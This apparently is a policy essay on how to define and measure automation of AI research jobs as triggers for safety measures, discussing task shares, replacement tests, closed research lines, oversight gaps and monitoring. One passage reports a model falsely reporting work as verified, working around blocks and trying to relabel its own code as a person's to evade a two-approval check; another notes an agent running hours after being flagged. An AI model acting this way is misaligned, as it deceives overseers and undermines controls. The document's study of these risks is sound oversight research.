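The whole-role definition also fits the wording of the policies. In October 2024 Anthropic set a weapons threshold at AI that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and a research threshold at AI that could "fully automate" a job. It could have used wording like "significantly help" for the research threshold if it had meant partial automation. If "fully" had meant "mostly", there would also have been less need for the separate acceleration test, which AI could meet while people still did some of the research.

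The wording is good evidence of what a company promised, although "fully" leaves open how much supervision the AI may have. It doesn't show that the company chose the right threshold, which depends on when the danger arises and how long the safeguards take to put in place.

### Could one small task block the threshold for ever?

Suppose the law or company policy required a human to sign a junior researcher's weekly request for computing time. Under a strict whole-role definition, the role would then never count as automated, even if AI did everything else. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic is considering requiring people to review and approve certain decisions as AI takes on more of the research, but hasn't said which ones.

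A defender of the whole-role definition can reply that the task list should exclude any task that no employer would pay someone to do as their only work. Nobody would hire a researcher just to fill in a form for half an hour a week. This exclusion removes the trivial tasks from a single job, but it works less well when a company runs AI on a large scale. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August 2026. If each needed half an hour of human form-filling a week, the total would be 15,000 hours a week, or 375 full-time jobs. An employer would pay people to do that, so the exclusion has to specify how many AI workers it assumes.

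Tasks that the law reserves for people need a different reply, because companies do pay people to approve things. For a threshold based on ability, the obvious solution is to ask whether AI could do the task well enough if the law or the company allowed it. A required human signature would then not, by itself, keep a job from meeting the threshold.

If the aim is to find out whether people still have control, it would be wrong to ignore every approval, because someone who might refuse to sign is a real check on the AI. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a company could measure this by deliberately slipping flawed proposals in among those that agents submit for approval and recording how many people reject. If people approve nearly all the flawed proposals, their signatures are a formality and shouldn't stop the role from counting as automated. Their review still matters if they catch most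 of the flaws.

The AI Futures Project's model assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every important coding task, because the project considers it unrealistic that people will always be better at some of them. The word "important" makes this assumption much easier to believe, but someone has to decide which tasks are important, or which are trivial if the rule excludes those. These decisions bring back some of the judgement about weights that the whole-role definition was supposed to avoid, although deciding that a form is trivial is much easier than choosing between 80% and 90%.

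### Tasks that exist only because people do the work

Human researchers write memos to share what they know with colleagues, and they hold meetings to divide up the work. A team of AI agents might share all its notes automatically and need neither. A definition that still required AI to be good at meetings would test its skill at human office routines instead of its ability to do research.

The natural reply is to define the role by its outputs, such as working code, reliable results and well-chosen experiments. The AI Futures Project's tests do roughly this, since they are based on how productive an AI project would be without its human staff. They also use a present-day human staff as a fixed standard, so the job doesn't change as AI takes over parts of it. Anthropic's entry-level threshold had no such standard.

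This reply mostly succeeds, but some of the tasks it removes have a second purpose. People use a memo to coordinate work, but also to understand the work and find faults in it. If the definition leaves out explanations, AI could meet the threshold with work that nobody can follow. One solution is for the role's outputs to include an account of the work that a competent person can check. This would make the threshold harder to meet, but the definition would no longer treat oversight as office routine.

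### Would the alarm come too late?

The most serious objection to requiring every task is that AI won't reach human level on all of them at the same time, so by the time it can do the last one, it will probably be far better than people at most of the others.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts give an idea of the delay. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coders at leading companies about twice as fast, and that they would be about 20 times as fast when the Automated Coder arrived (the project's full model put this second figure at 32). He also estimated that the gain over unaided work was doubling every five months. On his estimates, coders would be five times as fast about eleven months before the Automated Coder arrived, and ten times as fast about five months before. Research as a whole would speed up less, because experiments also need computing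 power, but a company would be working very differently long before AI met the threshold.

The delay depends on how difficulty is distributed across the tasks, which the project treats as uncertain. AI might become able to do nearly all of them at about the same time, in which case the whole-role definition would add little delay. Or some hard tasks might remain beyond AI until long after it has mastered most of the work.

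There may also be little time left after the threshold is met. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence at 30% within a year and 60% within three years. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. These are one forecaster's judgements about something that has never happened, but even a 30% chance would be a strong reason to start a year-long security project before the threshold is met.

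Some of the danger doesn't depend on complete automation. Pistillo and colleagues argue that the risks of losing control could begin to appear now, because agents already do much of the research and could influence how companies train and test later models. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. An agent with access could do damage during such a delay even if it couldn't do the reviewer's job.

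The usual reply is that earlier thresholds can cover this period. A company could require better monitoring when AI does half the work, stronger security when progress speeds up, and its most demanding safeguards when it no longer needs human researchers. Anthropic's July 2026 policy says that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

This would solve the problem if the earlier thresholds existed and the company kept to them. Anthropic's record is mixed. It demoted the autonomy threshold and dropped the entry-level one, but its acceleration test worked as an earlier trigger in November 2026, when people still held all the research jobs.

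The reply also weakens the argument that percentages are arbitrary. An earlier threshold has to use some partial measure, such as a share of tasks, a speedup or a level of autonomy, and someone has to choose the number. If arbitrary numbers are acceptable there, arbitrariness can't be a decisive objection to the task-share definition. A whole-role threshold could still reasonably trigger a company's strictest safeguards, but only if something else had prompted the company to prepare them in time.

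## The case for counting most of the tasks

A whole-role threshold needs an earlier trigger, and a task-share threshold could provide it. A company would act once AI could do, say, 60% or 80% of a researcher's work, while people were still doing the rest.

### Time to build safeguards

Suppose a safeguard takes L months to build, and the share of a role that AI can do rises by g percentage points a month. For the safeguard to be ready when AI can do the whole role, the company has to start when the share reaches

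100 − g × L.

If the share rises 5 points a month, an eight-month project has to start at 60% and a twelve-month project at 40% to finish by the time the share reaches 100%. That rate is plausible, since the share of research and development that AI led at Anthropic rose from 1% to 26% in the five months to August 2026. Those figures describe use rather than ability, and progress may not follow a straight line, so the formula gives only a rough starting point. But any safeguard that takes months to build needs a trigger below 100%.

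Some safeguards would take much longer than a year to put in place. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development. A credible pause would require developers in several countries to verify that the others had stopped, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Governments took decades to build the systems that verify arms-control treaties. A threshold reached only when the last task is automated would come far too late to prompt work on similar systems for AI.

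AI may also change research a great deal before it can do all of the work. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Epoch AI notes that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could start well before full automation.

### Work that nobody reads

The risk may also grow with the amount of AI's work that people don't check. A team might produce 100 pieces of work a week and have time to check only 20 of them carefully. If AI does 10 pieces, people can check them all. If it does 50, then 30 go unchecked, and if it does 90, then 70 go unchecked. Going from 90 to 100 adds only 10 more, so most of the unchecked work appears before AI does everything.

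In practice the total grows too. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who could read only as much code as an average engineer wrote in 2024 would get through about 2% of one colleague's output. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes roughly 90% of Anthropic's coding tool, and the team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code. The same is probably true of many large programs written by people, but somebody once understood each part of those programs.

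*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a GovAI paper from March 2026 by Chan and colleagues, defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation can widen this gap, but it can also narrow it, because researchers who no longer write code have more time to review it, and because AI agents leave detailed logs that a company can monitor continuously. Human employees would be unlikely to accept such monitoring.

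AI can also do some of the checking, but Anthropic estimated that an automated review of every code change would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. The risk of unchecked work therefore depends on whether checking keeps up with the amount of work AI does. A company could measure this risk directly by tracking how often AI's work turns out to be defective and how closely people had reviewed it, as the GovAI paper proposes. The share of work that AI does is a simpler but less direct measure of the same risk.

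### Seeing the threshold coming

A whole-role test would have given the same result at Anthropic in March and August 2026, even though the share of AI-led work had risen 26-fold. A task share lets people see change while it is happening. Epoch AI has drawn up a list of research tasks so that it can track the fraction AI automates and extrapolate the trend. The list can also help people interpret a model's improved test score by showing which parts of the job the test covers.

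A defender of the whole-role definition could accept all of this and reply that a company can track the share every month and still wait for 100% before it acts. On this view, being easy to track is a reason to publish the share, not to use it as the threshold. As a compromise, the company could act when it forecasts that full automation is a year away. But that forecast would depend heavily on the share, and the company would have to decide how confident it needed to be. It would then in effect be using a partial threshold, and outsiders would find it harder to check than a published percentage.

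The share may not give much warning, either. It could grow quickly while AI takes over the easier tasks and then slow down, or a new model could add many tasks at once. Anthropic told investors that its data on the pace of progress arrive with a delay, so it might not recognise a sharp acceleration until afterwards. Chan and colleagues concede that many of their own metrics have this problem. Tests of what AI can do give earlier warning than records of what people use it for, but it is harder to use them to predict how research will change.

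### Why the last tasks can mislead

An AI that can write code, run experiments and analyse the results might still be unable to get computing time from a busy colleague. Under a whole-role definition, a junior researcher's job would then not count as automated, but we would learn little from that failure about how quickly the AI could improve its successor.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about a much more important task, choosing what to work on. It thinks most AI progress is incremental. Researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at this. Even if Claude never developed good research judgement, people could spend most of their time setting direction while it did the rest, and each person would steer far more work than before. Anthropic admits that the field also depends on breakthroughs that arrive years apart. If those matter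 more than it thinks, the tasks left to people are a better guide to AI's power than this argument suggests.

The best evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic. According to Globaia's summary, the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the increase, although METR was very uncertain about this figure. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Most of the gain came from AI helping researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. AI was therefore having a large effect while still clearly unable to do the whole job.

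This evidence is also a problem for the task-share definition. AI led only 26% of the work in August, two months before the assessment, so a threshold of 80% AI-led work would probably have missed the doubling too. To detect it, the company would have needed a much lower threshold or a looser standard that counted close collaboration, which already covered more than 90% of the work.

### What GovAI would measure

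The GovAI paper proposes 14 metrics, because no single number tracks automation perfectly. Three of them are closely related to the task-share definition.

The first is performance on research tasks, such as writing software, reproducing published results and choosing which ideas to test. The paper recommends comparing AI with people where possible, and proposes experiments that compare people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. If AI alone does best, there is more potential for automation. If the mixed teams do best, people still add something, though what they add depends on how the teams work. Existing tests mostly cover software engineering and have clearer goals than real research, so high scores may exaggerate how much of the job AI can do.

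Another metric is how researchers spend their time. Software would classify what is on their screens, separating work such as coding and designing experiments from directing AI and reviewing its output. A large shift toward directing and reviewing would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss work done away from a screen, such as solving a problem on a walk, and employees may not want to be monitored.

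The capital share of research spending is easier to calculate:

capital share = computing costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100.

If AI replaces human labour, we would expect more of the budget to go to computing. A company that spends $80 million on computing and $20 million on everything else has a capital share of 80%. But if it doubles its computing budget for a larger training run, the share rises to 160 ÷ 180, or 89%, without AI taking over any tasks.

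Chan and colleagues recommend that companies and outside organisations start tracking these metrics and that governments support them. They don't say what level should trigger a safeguard or what that safeguard should be. Epoch AI doesn't set a trigger either, and presents its list as an additional source of evidence. Their work shows that parts of automation can be measured, which a task-share threshold requires, but anyone who wants such a threshold still has to argue for a specific percentage and response.

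### When 90% of the code is not 90% of the job

The share of code that AI writes can be a misleading measure of how much of the research job is automated. In September 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed at Anthropic, but people were still directing the development of the company's models.

Part of the problem is that coding is only one task. The hypothetical junior researcher spends 35% of the week writing experiment code. Even with partial credit, AI that writes 90% of that code covers only 31.5% of the role.

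A percentage also becomes less informative as it approaches 100. Suppose people keep writing 10 units of code a week. If AI's share rises from 90% to 99%, its output rises from 90 units to 990, an 11-fold increase. A company that reported only the percentage would make the trend appear to be ending, even though the amount of code to check had grown enormously.

The percentage also depends on what the company counts. In June, Anthropic put Claude's share at more than 80% of the code merged into its main codebase, but noted that its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more. The higher figure included scripts and experimental code. The lower one missed some of Claude's work, and the code not attributed to Claude included files that other software had generated automatically. Claude's share might have met an 85% threshold on the higher count but not on the lower one.

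A larger share of code also doesn't mean an equally large gain in productivity. If AI wrote 90% of the code and people wrote as much as before, there would be ten times as much code. One guess, in a post on Redwood Research's blog, was that engineers would become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value. Anthropic also warned in June that lines of code almost certainly overstated its productivity gains. Its engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but the median researcher in a March survey estimated a fourfold increase in output, and the company thought even that was probably too high.

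AI does some work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If Anthropic counted those four years as AI's work, AI's share of the work would rise sharply even though AI hadn't taken over anything from a person. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog considered the "fraction of work done by AIs" relatively useless because having AI changes what work a company does.

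These objections are strong against using AI's share of output as a threshold, but weaker against using its share of a fixed list of tasks, because 800 extra fixes don't add anything to the list. A share of a fixed list can still be misleading if AI does the easy tasks first. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could automate most research tasks while one human activity, such as setting the direction, still held back overall progress. Automating that last activity might then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

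### Can better rules fix the share?

One remedy is to weight tasks by the time they take, so that many quick, easy tasks can't dominate the result. But the weights have to come from a fixed date. Suppose AI takes over the five tasks that fill 33 hours of the junior researcher's week, and the researcher spends the freed time on the other five. If the company recalculates the weights from the new week, AI's share falls from 82.5% to zero, because the automated tasks no longer take any of the researcher's time. Surveys have a similar weakness because, as Chan and colleagues point out, researchers may stop reporting gains on a task once they no longer consider it part of their job.

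Fixed weights avoid this, but they leave out new work such as checking the AI's output. A company could keep the original task list for the threshold and report the new tasks separately.

Weighting tasks by value would give more credit for choosing good experiments, but research tasks depend on each other. A useful result requires both a worthwhile experiment and someone able to write the code and run it. There is no objective way to divide the value of the result between these tasks, so a company could choose weights that suited it.

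Requiring a minimum in each category deals more directly with the problem of easy tasks. Suppose the threshold requires AI to do 80% of the junior researcher's work overall and at least half of each of four categories: building and running experiments (20 hours), interpreting and reporting results (13), choosing experiments (3) and working with colleagues (4). AI that does the five tasks does 82.5% of the work but nothing in the last two categories, so it doesn't meet the threshold. A company could not meet the threshold just by having AI write nearly all its code.

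The drawback is that a small category can now keep the AI from meeting the threshold. If the AI also learned to choose experiments, it would reach 90% and still fail because of four hours a week with colleagues. The higher the minimum, the closer the rule comes to the whole-role definition, with the same risk of a late alarm. A minimum makes sense for disruptive safeguards such as a pause, where a false alarm would do a lot of damage. For less disruptive measures, such as extra monitoring or planning a security project, a plain share is better because it is met sooner.

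The percentage need not be arbitrary. If a company knows roughly how long a safeguard takes to build and how quickly the share of automated tasks is rising, it can work backwards to the percentage at which to start building. Its estimates may be badly wrong, so it should start at a lower percentage than it calculates and revise the number as evidence comes in. Different safeguards would then have different percentages, which is more sensible than choosing an arbitrary figure such as 80% for all of them.

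Gaming the measure is harder to prevent. A company could split an automated task into several to raise the share of tasks automated, or keep a person nominally in charge of a task so that it doesn't count as fully automated. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company trying to impress investors or customers might instead exaggerate it.

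If outsiders set the task list, weights and scoring rules in advance, many of these opportunities would disappear. Outsiders can make a start, as Epoch AI did with its list, but Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective" and acknowledges that people could divide the tasks more or less finely. Outsiders also need the company's help to find out what its researchers do and to update the list when the work changes.

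Outsiders also need access to check the results. Surveys designed by the company are a poor substitute. METR found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk assessors. The evaluators would monitor metrics including how much of the research is done by AI.

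Commercial secrecy limits what such evaluators can publish, but they may not need to publish everything. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could disclose that the company had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. A similar arrangement would let an evaluator announce that AI had passed 60% of a fixed task list without revealing how the company trains its models. The public would then have to trust the evaluator's judgement instead of a company's scoring of itself.

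## Replacement tests and other definitions in between

Under the replacement test, a role counts as automated when the employer could let the researcher go, hand any remaining work to others and lose nothing that matters. This avoids having to weight the tasks or decide whether AI must do all of them or only a certain percentage.

### Dropping the person

In the hypothetical junior researcher's week, AI does five of the ten tasks and leaves seven hours of work. If the researcher leaves, the two hours of meetings mostly disappear, because they existed to keep the researcher and the team informed about each other. Somebody still has to spend five hours choosing experiments, reviewing code, requesting computing time and finding out what the AI needs to know. Five colleagues could each take on an hour of that. The role would then pass the replacement test when AI does 82.5% of the work by time,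 with people still doing several of the tasks.

The answer changes if the company wants to drop many junior researchers at once. Suppose N of them leave, each leaves behind r hours of work a week, and the M colleagues who stay can each spare c hours. The company can manage only if

N × r ≤ M × c.

If 20 colleagues can spare two hours each, they have 40 hours in total. At five hours per departure, the company could lose at most eight junior researchers. If somebody also has to spend six hours checking the AI's output for each departure, the hours per departure (r) rise to 11 and the company could lose at most three. So a threshold based on replacement has to specify whether it means replacing one junior researcher or all of them.

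The test can also fail when AI does 95% of the work. Suppose AI learns to choose experiments and take part in meetings, which leaves the researcher with two hours of code review, requests and gathering context. The researcher works with one colleague, and the company requires someone other than the author to approve each code change. The colleague can't approve their own changes, so the team can't release anything without the researcher's one hour of reviewing.

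"Nothing that matters" is also hard to define. A manager who looks only at this year's output may see no loss from dropping the junior staff, but in five years the company may be short of experienced researchers because it stopped training them. Hiring figures are inconclusive too, since companies also cut jobs to save money and keep people out of loyalty or caution.

### What Anthropic asked its staff

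Anthropic put a version of the replacement question to its own staff for three models between November 2025 and April 2026.

| Model | Staff asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | Can it completely automate a junior researcher? | None said yes; two said nearly, with caveats |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Could it replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest scaffolding? | Five gave it a better chance than "unlikely" at first; none did after follow-up, though one never answered directly |
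| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | Is it a replacement now, or could it be with three months of scaffolding work? | One said it was already; four gave it a 50% chance |

Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

Anthropic asked its staff to assess its models because the models were passing its automated tests, which covered short pieces of a junior researcher's work rather than the whole role. For Opus 4.5, it recruited 18 people, mainly from the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool, Claude Code. They spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks. Anthropic had decided that it could rule out that the model had reached the threshold if fewer than half of them thought it could automate the job and their median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold. Eight of them could therefore have said yes without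 preventing Anthropic from ruling it out, although Anthropic also considered their comments.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic said the threshold required competence over long stretches of work and was "not merely a stand-in" for doing most of an entry-level researcher's short tasks. This strongly supports the whole-role reading of the old wording.

The survey questions were stricter than the replacement test in one respect. A "drop-in" replacement has to take over the person's place in the team, but an employer applying the replacement test can reorganise the team so that nobody needs to fill that place. Staff could correctly answer that the model was not a drop-in replacement even if their managers stopped hiring junior researchers.

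These answers are limited evidence of what the models can do. Even if the 18 people asked about Opus 4.5 had been a random sample of the staff, getting no yes answers would be compatible with about 15% of all staff thinking the model could do the job. They weren't a random sample, and a vote is an odd way to settle the question. The one person who said yes to Mythos Preview may have been mistaken, or may have worked in an area where AI could do everything.

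METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* treats the small sample as a minor problem and the answer options as a significant one. The lowest option for Opus 4.6 was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who saw a 45% chance would have chosen the same answer as someone who saw a 0.1% chance. Anthropic's policy at the time required it to act if it couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold, so 15 people who each saw a 45% chance would have been alarming. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

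The respondents also had reasons to lean in either direction. They could tell from the title and opening of the Opus 4.6 survey that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a level that carried extra obligations. One table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this framing might lead people to understate what the model could do. Heavy users of Claude Code, however, may be unusually enthusiastic about it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure. Nobody has measured which of these biases is larger.

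The follow-up interviews are harder to defend. Anthropic contacted the five people whose answers implied that Opus 4.6 might qualify. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic questioned only the people who had given high answers, so the follow-up could lower the count but not raise it, even though some of the other 11 may have misunderstood the question too.

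Anthropic held no such conversations about Mythos Preview and suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had. The fairest comparison is therefore between the original answers. Five of 16 people gave Opus 4.6 a better chance than "unlikely", and five of 18 thought Mythos Preview either qualified already or had a 50% chance of doing so within three months. Mythos Preview was a much stronger model, so either the respondents had raised their idea of what an entry-level researcher does, or surveys of this size can't detect the difference.

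The scaffolding clause makes the question more realistic, because a company would adapt its tools before giving a model someone's job. Scaffolding can also make a large difference to performance. On one test of speeding up code, Opus 4.6 reached a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427-fold with an experimental one. But the clause means respondents must forecast what engineers could build around the model. Some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already qualify with powerful enough scaffolding, so the answer "none" depended on the word "modest". METR, which has run trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity, doubts that people can accurately judge even AI's present effect on their work.

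Anthropic concluded that the April survey was consistent with Mythos Preview not being a drop-in replacement. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Claude Mythos The System Card* that this is the wrong question, since the answers didn't rule out that it was one. He is right about the vote, but the respondents' comments are better evidence. They thought the model was worse than an entry-level colleague at managing a vague, week-long task, understanding the organisation's priorities, checking its work and judging what was worth doing. Anthropic had also found many real research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed and that a new human researcher would have found straightforward.

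### From votes to examples of failure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, has no staff survey on replacement. By then the question under the policy was whether AI could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic relied on its staff's daily experience with the model and supported its conclusion with examples from 886 everyday uses.

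It looked for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. In 41 of the 886 uses, the model presented an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. In nine, it worked around a block instead of stopping. In one of these, it tried to label its own code as a person's so that the code would need one approval instead of two, but a permission check stopped it. METR also tested the model and thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

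Outsiders can dispute examples more easily than the results of an informal poll. But Anthropic chose the examples and gave no comparable count of its human staff's mistakes. Without that count, a model that guesses in 5% of cases might be unable to replace any researcher, or it might be better than some junior ones.

Anthropic kept the same conclusion for some months. It still judged Mythos 5.1 to be "well below" its human researchers and engineers, but in November it called its negative verdict on Mythos 5.2 uncertain.

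A model that fails the replacement test can still speed up research a great deal. In April, Anthropic thought it unlikely that Mythos Preview could dramatically accelerate progress without being able to replace most researchers. It expected such an acceleration to require AI that could fill many senior roles or that had extreme ability in a few core areas. On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its acceleration threshold, and on 10 November, Zinner reports, it told them that it had. People still held all the research jobs. Anthropic based this determination partly on models it expected to build, and AI may have had the extreme narrow abilities it had mentioned. Either way, AI's failure to replace people had been weak evidence that progress would not accelerate.

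### Preferring AI to an intern

In July 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. He was answering a question about OpenAI's progress towards an automated research intern, which the company announced two months later.

Brown's remark is closer to a task-share claim than to a replacement test, because he could prefer the model for eight tasks out of ten and still need somebody for the other two. The remark also sets no fixed standard, since the model only has to be more useful to him than an intern. An intern takes up a senior researcher's time and may leave after three months, so the model could be the better choice even if its work were slightly worse.

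The remark is weak evidence on its own, because Brown works for the company that makes the model and gave a single overall judgement without a list of tasks. The same article suggests that human internships at OpenAI are likely to be scarce. Cutting internships because the model did the work would be better evidence of replacement than any researcher's preference. Even then, OpenAI might find out only later whether it had lost a useful way to recruit.

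### An organisation without its people, or without its AI

In her milestones on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra extends the replacement test to a whole organisation or industry, comparing the loss of its people with the loss of its AI. AI reaches adequacy when it can keep the work going at all without people. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people. It reaches supremacy when progress would speed up if the people left. Computers have already reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner no longer helps.

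Let B be the output of people and AI together, P the output of people alone and A the output of AI alone. Losing the people costs a fraction (B − A)/B of the output, and losing the AI costs (B − P)/B. The second fraction is larger exactly when A is greater than P. The milestones therefore lie on one scale:

- adequacy: A > 0
- parity: A > P
- supremacy: A > B.

Under Cotra's earlier definition, full automation means that firing the technical staff would cause a slowdown of less than 25%. This requires A > 0.75 × B, a threshold that falls between parity and supremacy for most plausible values.

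In the ten-task example, the researcher alone produces one week's worth of work in a week, so P = 1. With AI doing 33 of the 40 hours, the same work takes the researcher seven hours. If there are enough good experiments and computing power, and nobody has to check the AI's work, the pair can produce 40 ÷ 7, or about 5.7, weeks' worth of work in a week, so B ≈ 5.7.

The value of A depends on what happens when no human chooses the next experiment. If the AI stops, A is 0 and the AI hasn't reached adequacy. If it instead chooses experiments badly, handles the other residual tasks clumsily, and produces two weeks' worth of work, A is 2, which is above the parity threshold of 1. But dropping the researcher would cut output from 5.7 to 2, a loss of 65%, and no sensible employer would do that. To keep the loss below 25%, the AI would have to produce more than 4.3 weeks' worth alone.

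AI can therefore reach parity well before an employer could do without the person. Adequacy is like the whole-role definition with a very low standard, since AI has to do all the indispensable tasks but may do them badly. Supremacy is stricter than the whole-role definition, because a person might still be able to improve the result even when AI does every task as well as the employer requires.

These milestones avoid task lists and weights, but nobody can test them directly, because no leading company will send its whole research staff home to do so. Cotra thinks AI research hasn't reached adequacy. She expects that agents left alone would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, though she says she wouldn't be very surprised to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy. This could easily happen without anyone noticing, since nobody would hand research over to AI that could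 barely cope.

The result also depends on how long the people or the AI are away. For a week, agents could work through experiments that people had already chosen and seem adequate, but they might run out of good ideas in the second month. People who lose their AI may need months to relearn code they no longer understand, so P would be low at first and then recover. In the short run, AI could reach parity without improving, because people had become worse at working without it.

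A company could see which tasks stop first during holidays, when agents run with fewer people around, and during outages, when people work without AI. These periods are too short to show whether the agents or the people could carry on alone.

### A minimum in every category

Requiring AI to do some of each kind of work is much easier to test. The rule described earlier requires AI to do 80% of the work overall and at least half of the work in each of four categories, so AI that does only the first five tasks fails it.

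The weakness is that whoever draws the categories can decide the outcome, much as someone who chooses the weights can. Merging choosing experiments (3 hours) with interpreting and reporting results (13 hours) gives a category in which AI does 13 of 16 hours, or 81%. Merging working with colleagues (4 hours) with building and running experiments (20 hours) gives one in which AI does 20 of 24 hours, or 83%. With these two categories instead of the original four, the same AI now passes easily.

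Basing the categories on the danger would help. Pistillo and colleagues divide tasks into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do, and propose that companies report the level of AI automation in each category. They intend the reports to inform governments, and they set no minimum level. A company could turn this into a threshold that is met when AI leads a certain share of research decisions, with no minimum for routine office work. In the ten-task example, AI that learned to choose experiments would then meet the threshold while doing 90% of the work by time, even without doing the four hours with colleagues.

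In April 2026, a minimum for judgement would probably have decided the result, since many of the weaknesses that Anthropic's staff saw in Mythos Preview concerned judgement. Such a rule would still not account for differences within a category. AI could choose the next experiment half the time by handling only the obvious cases, such as rerunning a test with more data, while people made every choice that affected the project's direction.

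### Closed lines of research

All these definitions can miss a small part of a company where AI already does everything. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose flagging any closed line of research, meaning one in which AI leads every task, even if people still supervise the work.

An average can hide such a line. Suppose two companies each have 20 lines of equal size. In the first, AI leads all the work in one line and 22% of the work in each of the others. In the second, AI leads about 26% of the work in every line. Both would report that AI leads about 26% of their work, which is the share Anthropic reported for August 2026, but the first might already have a process in which AI keeps improving AI with little human involvement. Anthropic found no measured part of its work that AI did fully autonomously, but this doesn't rule out a closed line, because AI-led work includes work that people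 supervise.

The junior researcher's role as a whole wouldn't raise the flag, since people still do five of the ten tasks. But suppose the researcher divides the week between making training code faster and studying why a model gives wrong answers. In the speed project, a timer scores every attempt, so AI can choose the next experiment by trying whatever looks fastest. The project has its own allowance of computing time, an automated check replaces code review, and nobody needs to meet about it. The speed project is then a closed line, even though the employer still needs the researcher for the other project.

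This detects something that the replacement test and the averages miss, but a closed line is not necessarily dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues contrast an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with one that could design new kinds of model and influence how a company trains and tests them. Both could work in closed lines, but only the second could shape its successors' goals. For this reason, they also propose tracking the resources that agents can use without approval, especially computing power. A closed line with a small, fixed budget deserves much less attention than one that can start large training runs.

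The definition also depends on where a line begins and ends. Software has tuned training settings automatically for years, so if each tuning job counts as a line, companies already have closed lines. If all work on a new model counts as one line, a single human decision keeps it open. A minimum size, such as a share of the company's research computing, would exclude trivial cases, but a company could stay below it by splitting a line in two.

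The boundary also determines whether Anthropic's project on weaker models supervising stronger ones was a closed line, because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. If those choices fall outside the line, Anthropic had a closed line by April 2026, although AI had led less than 1% of the company's research and development as recently as February.

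## How research work is divided into tasks

Residual tasks, shares of a role and closed lines of research all depend on how the work is divided into tasks. Lists of AI research tasks range from 15 entries to 378, and the choice of list can change the result even when the AI and the work stay the same.

### Fifteen tasks for a whole occupation

Economists who study automation usually start with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database with about 20,000 task descriptions covering more than 900 occupations. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, looked closely at 19 studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 had used O\*NET. Many of these studies score each task and combine the scores into one for the occupation. The scores can come from experts, from a language model, or from records of what people ask AI to do. A few researchers skip the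 tasks and ask directly how AI will affect the occupation.

The closest O\*NET occupation to an AI researcher is probably "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. Epoch AI says these tasks are far too vague. The first is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

At least five of the hypothetical junior researcher's ten tasks would fit that description: writing experiment code, running jobs, analysing results, choosing the next experiment and reviewing code. AI can do the first three but not the other two. A strict rater would score the broad task 0, leaving out 26 hours a week of work that AI can do. A lenient rater would score it 1 even though two of the tasks still need a person, and might then declare the job automated too early under the whole-role definition.

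O\*NET covers the whole US economy, so it can't describe one small, fast-changing profession in much detail. Broad task scores also have a poor record as forecasts. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) summarises earlier research in which such methods explained perhaps 1–10% of the changes in hiring and wages during previous waves of automation.

### Asking researchers what they do

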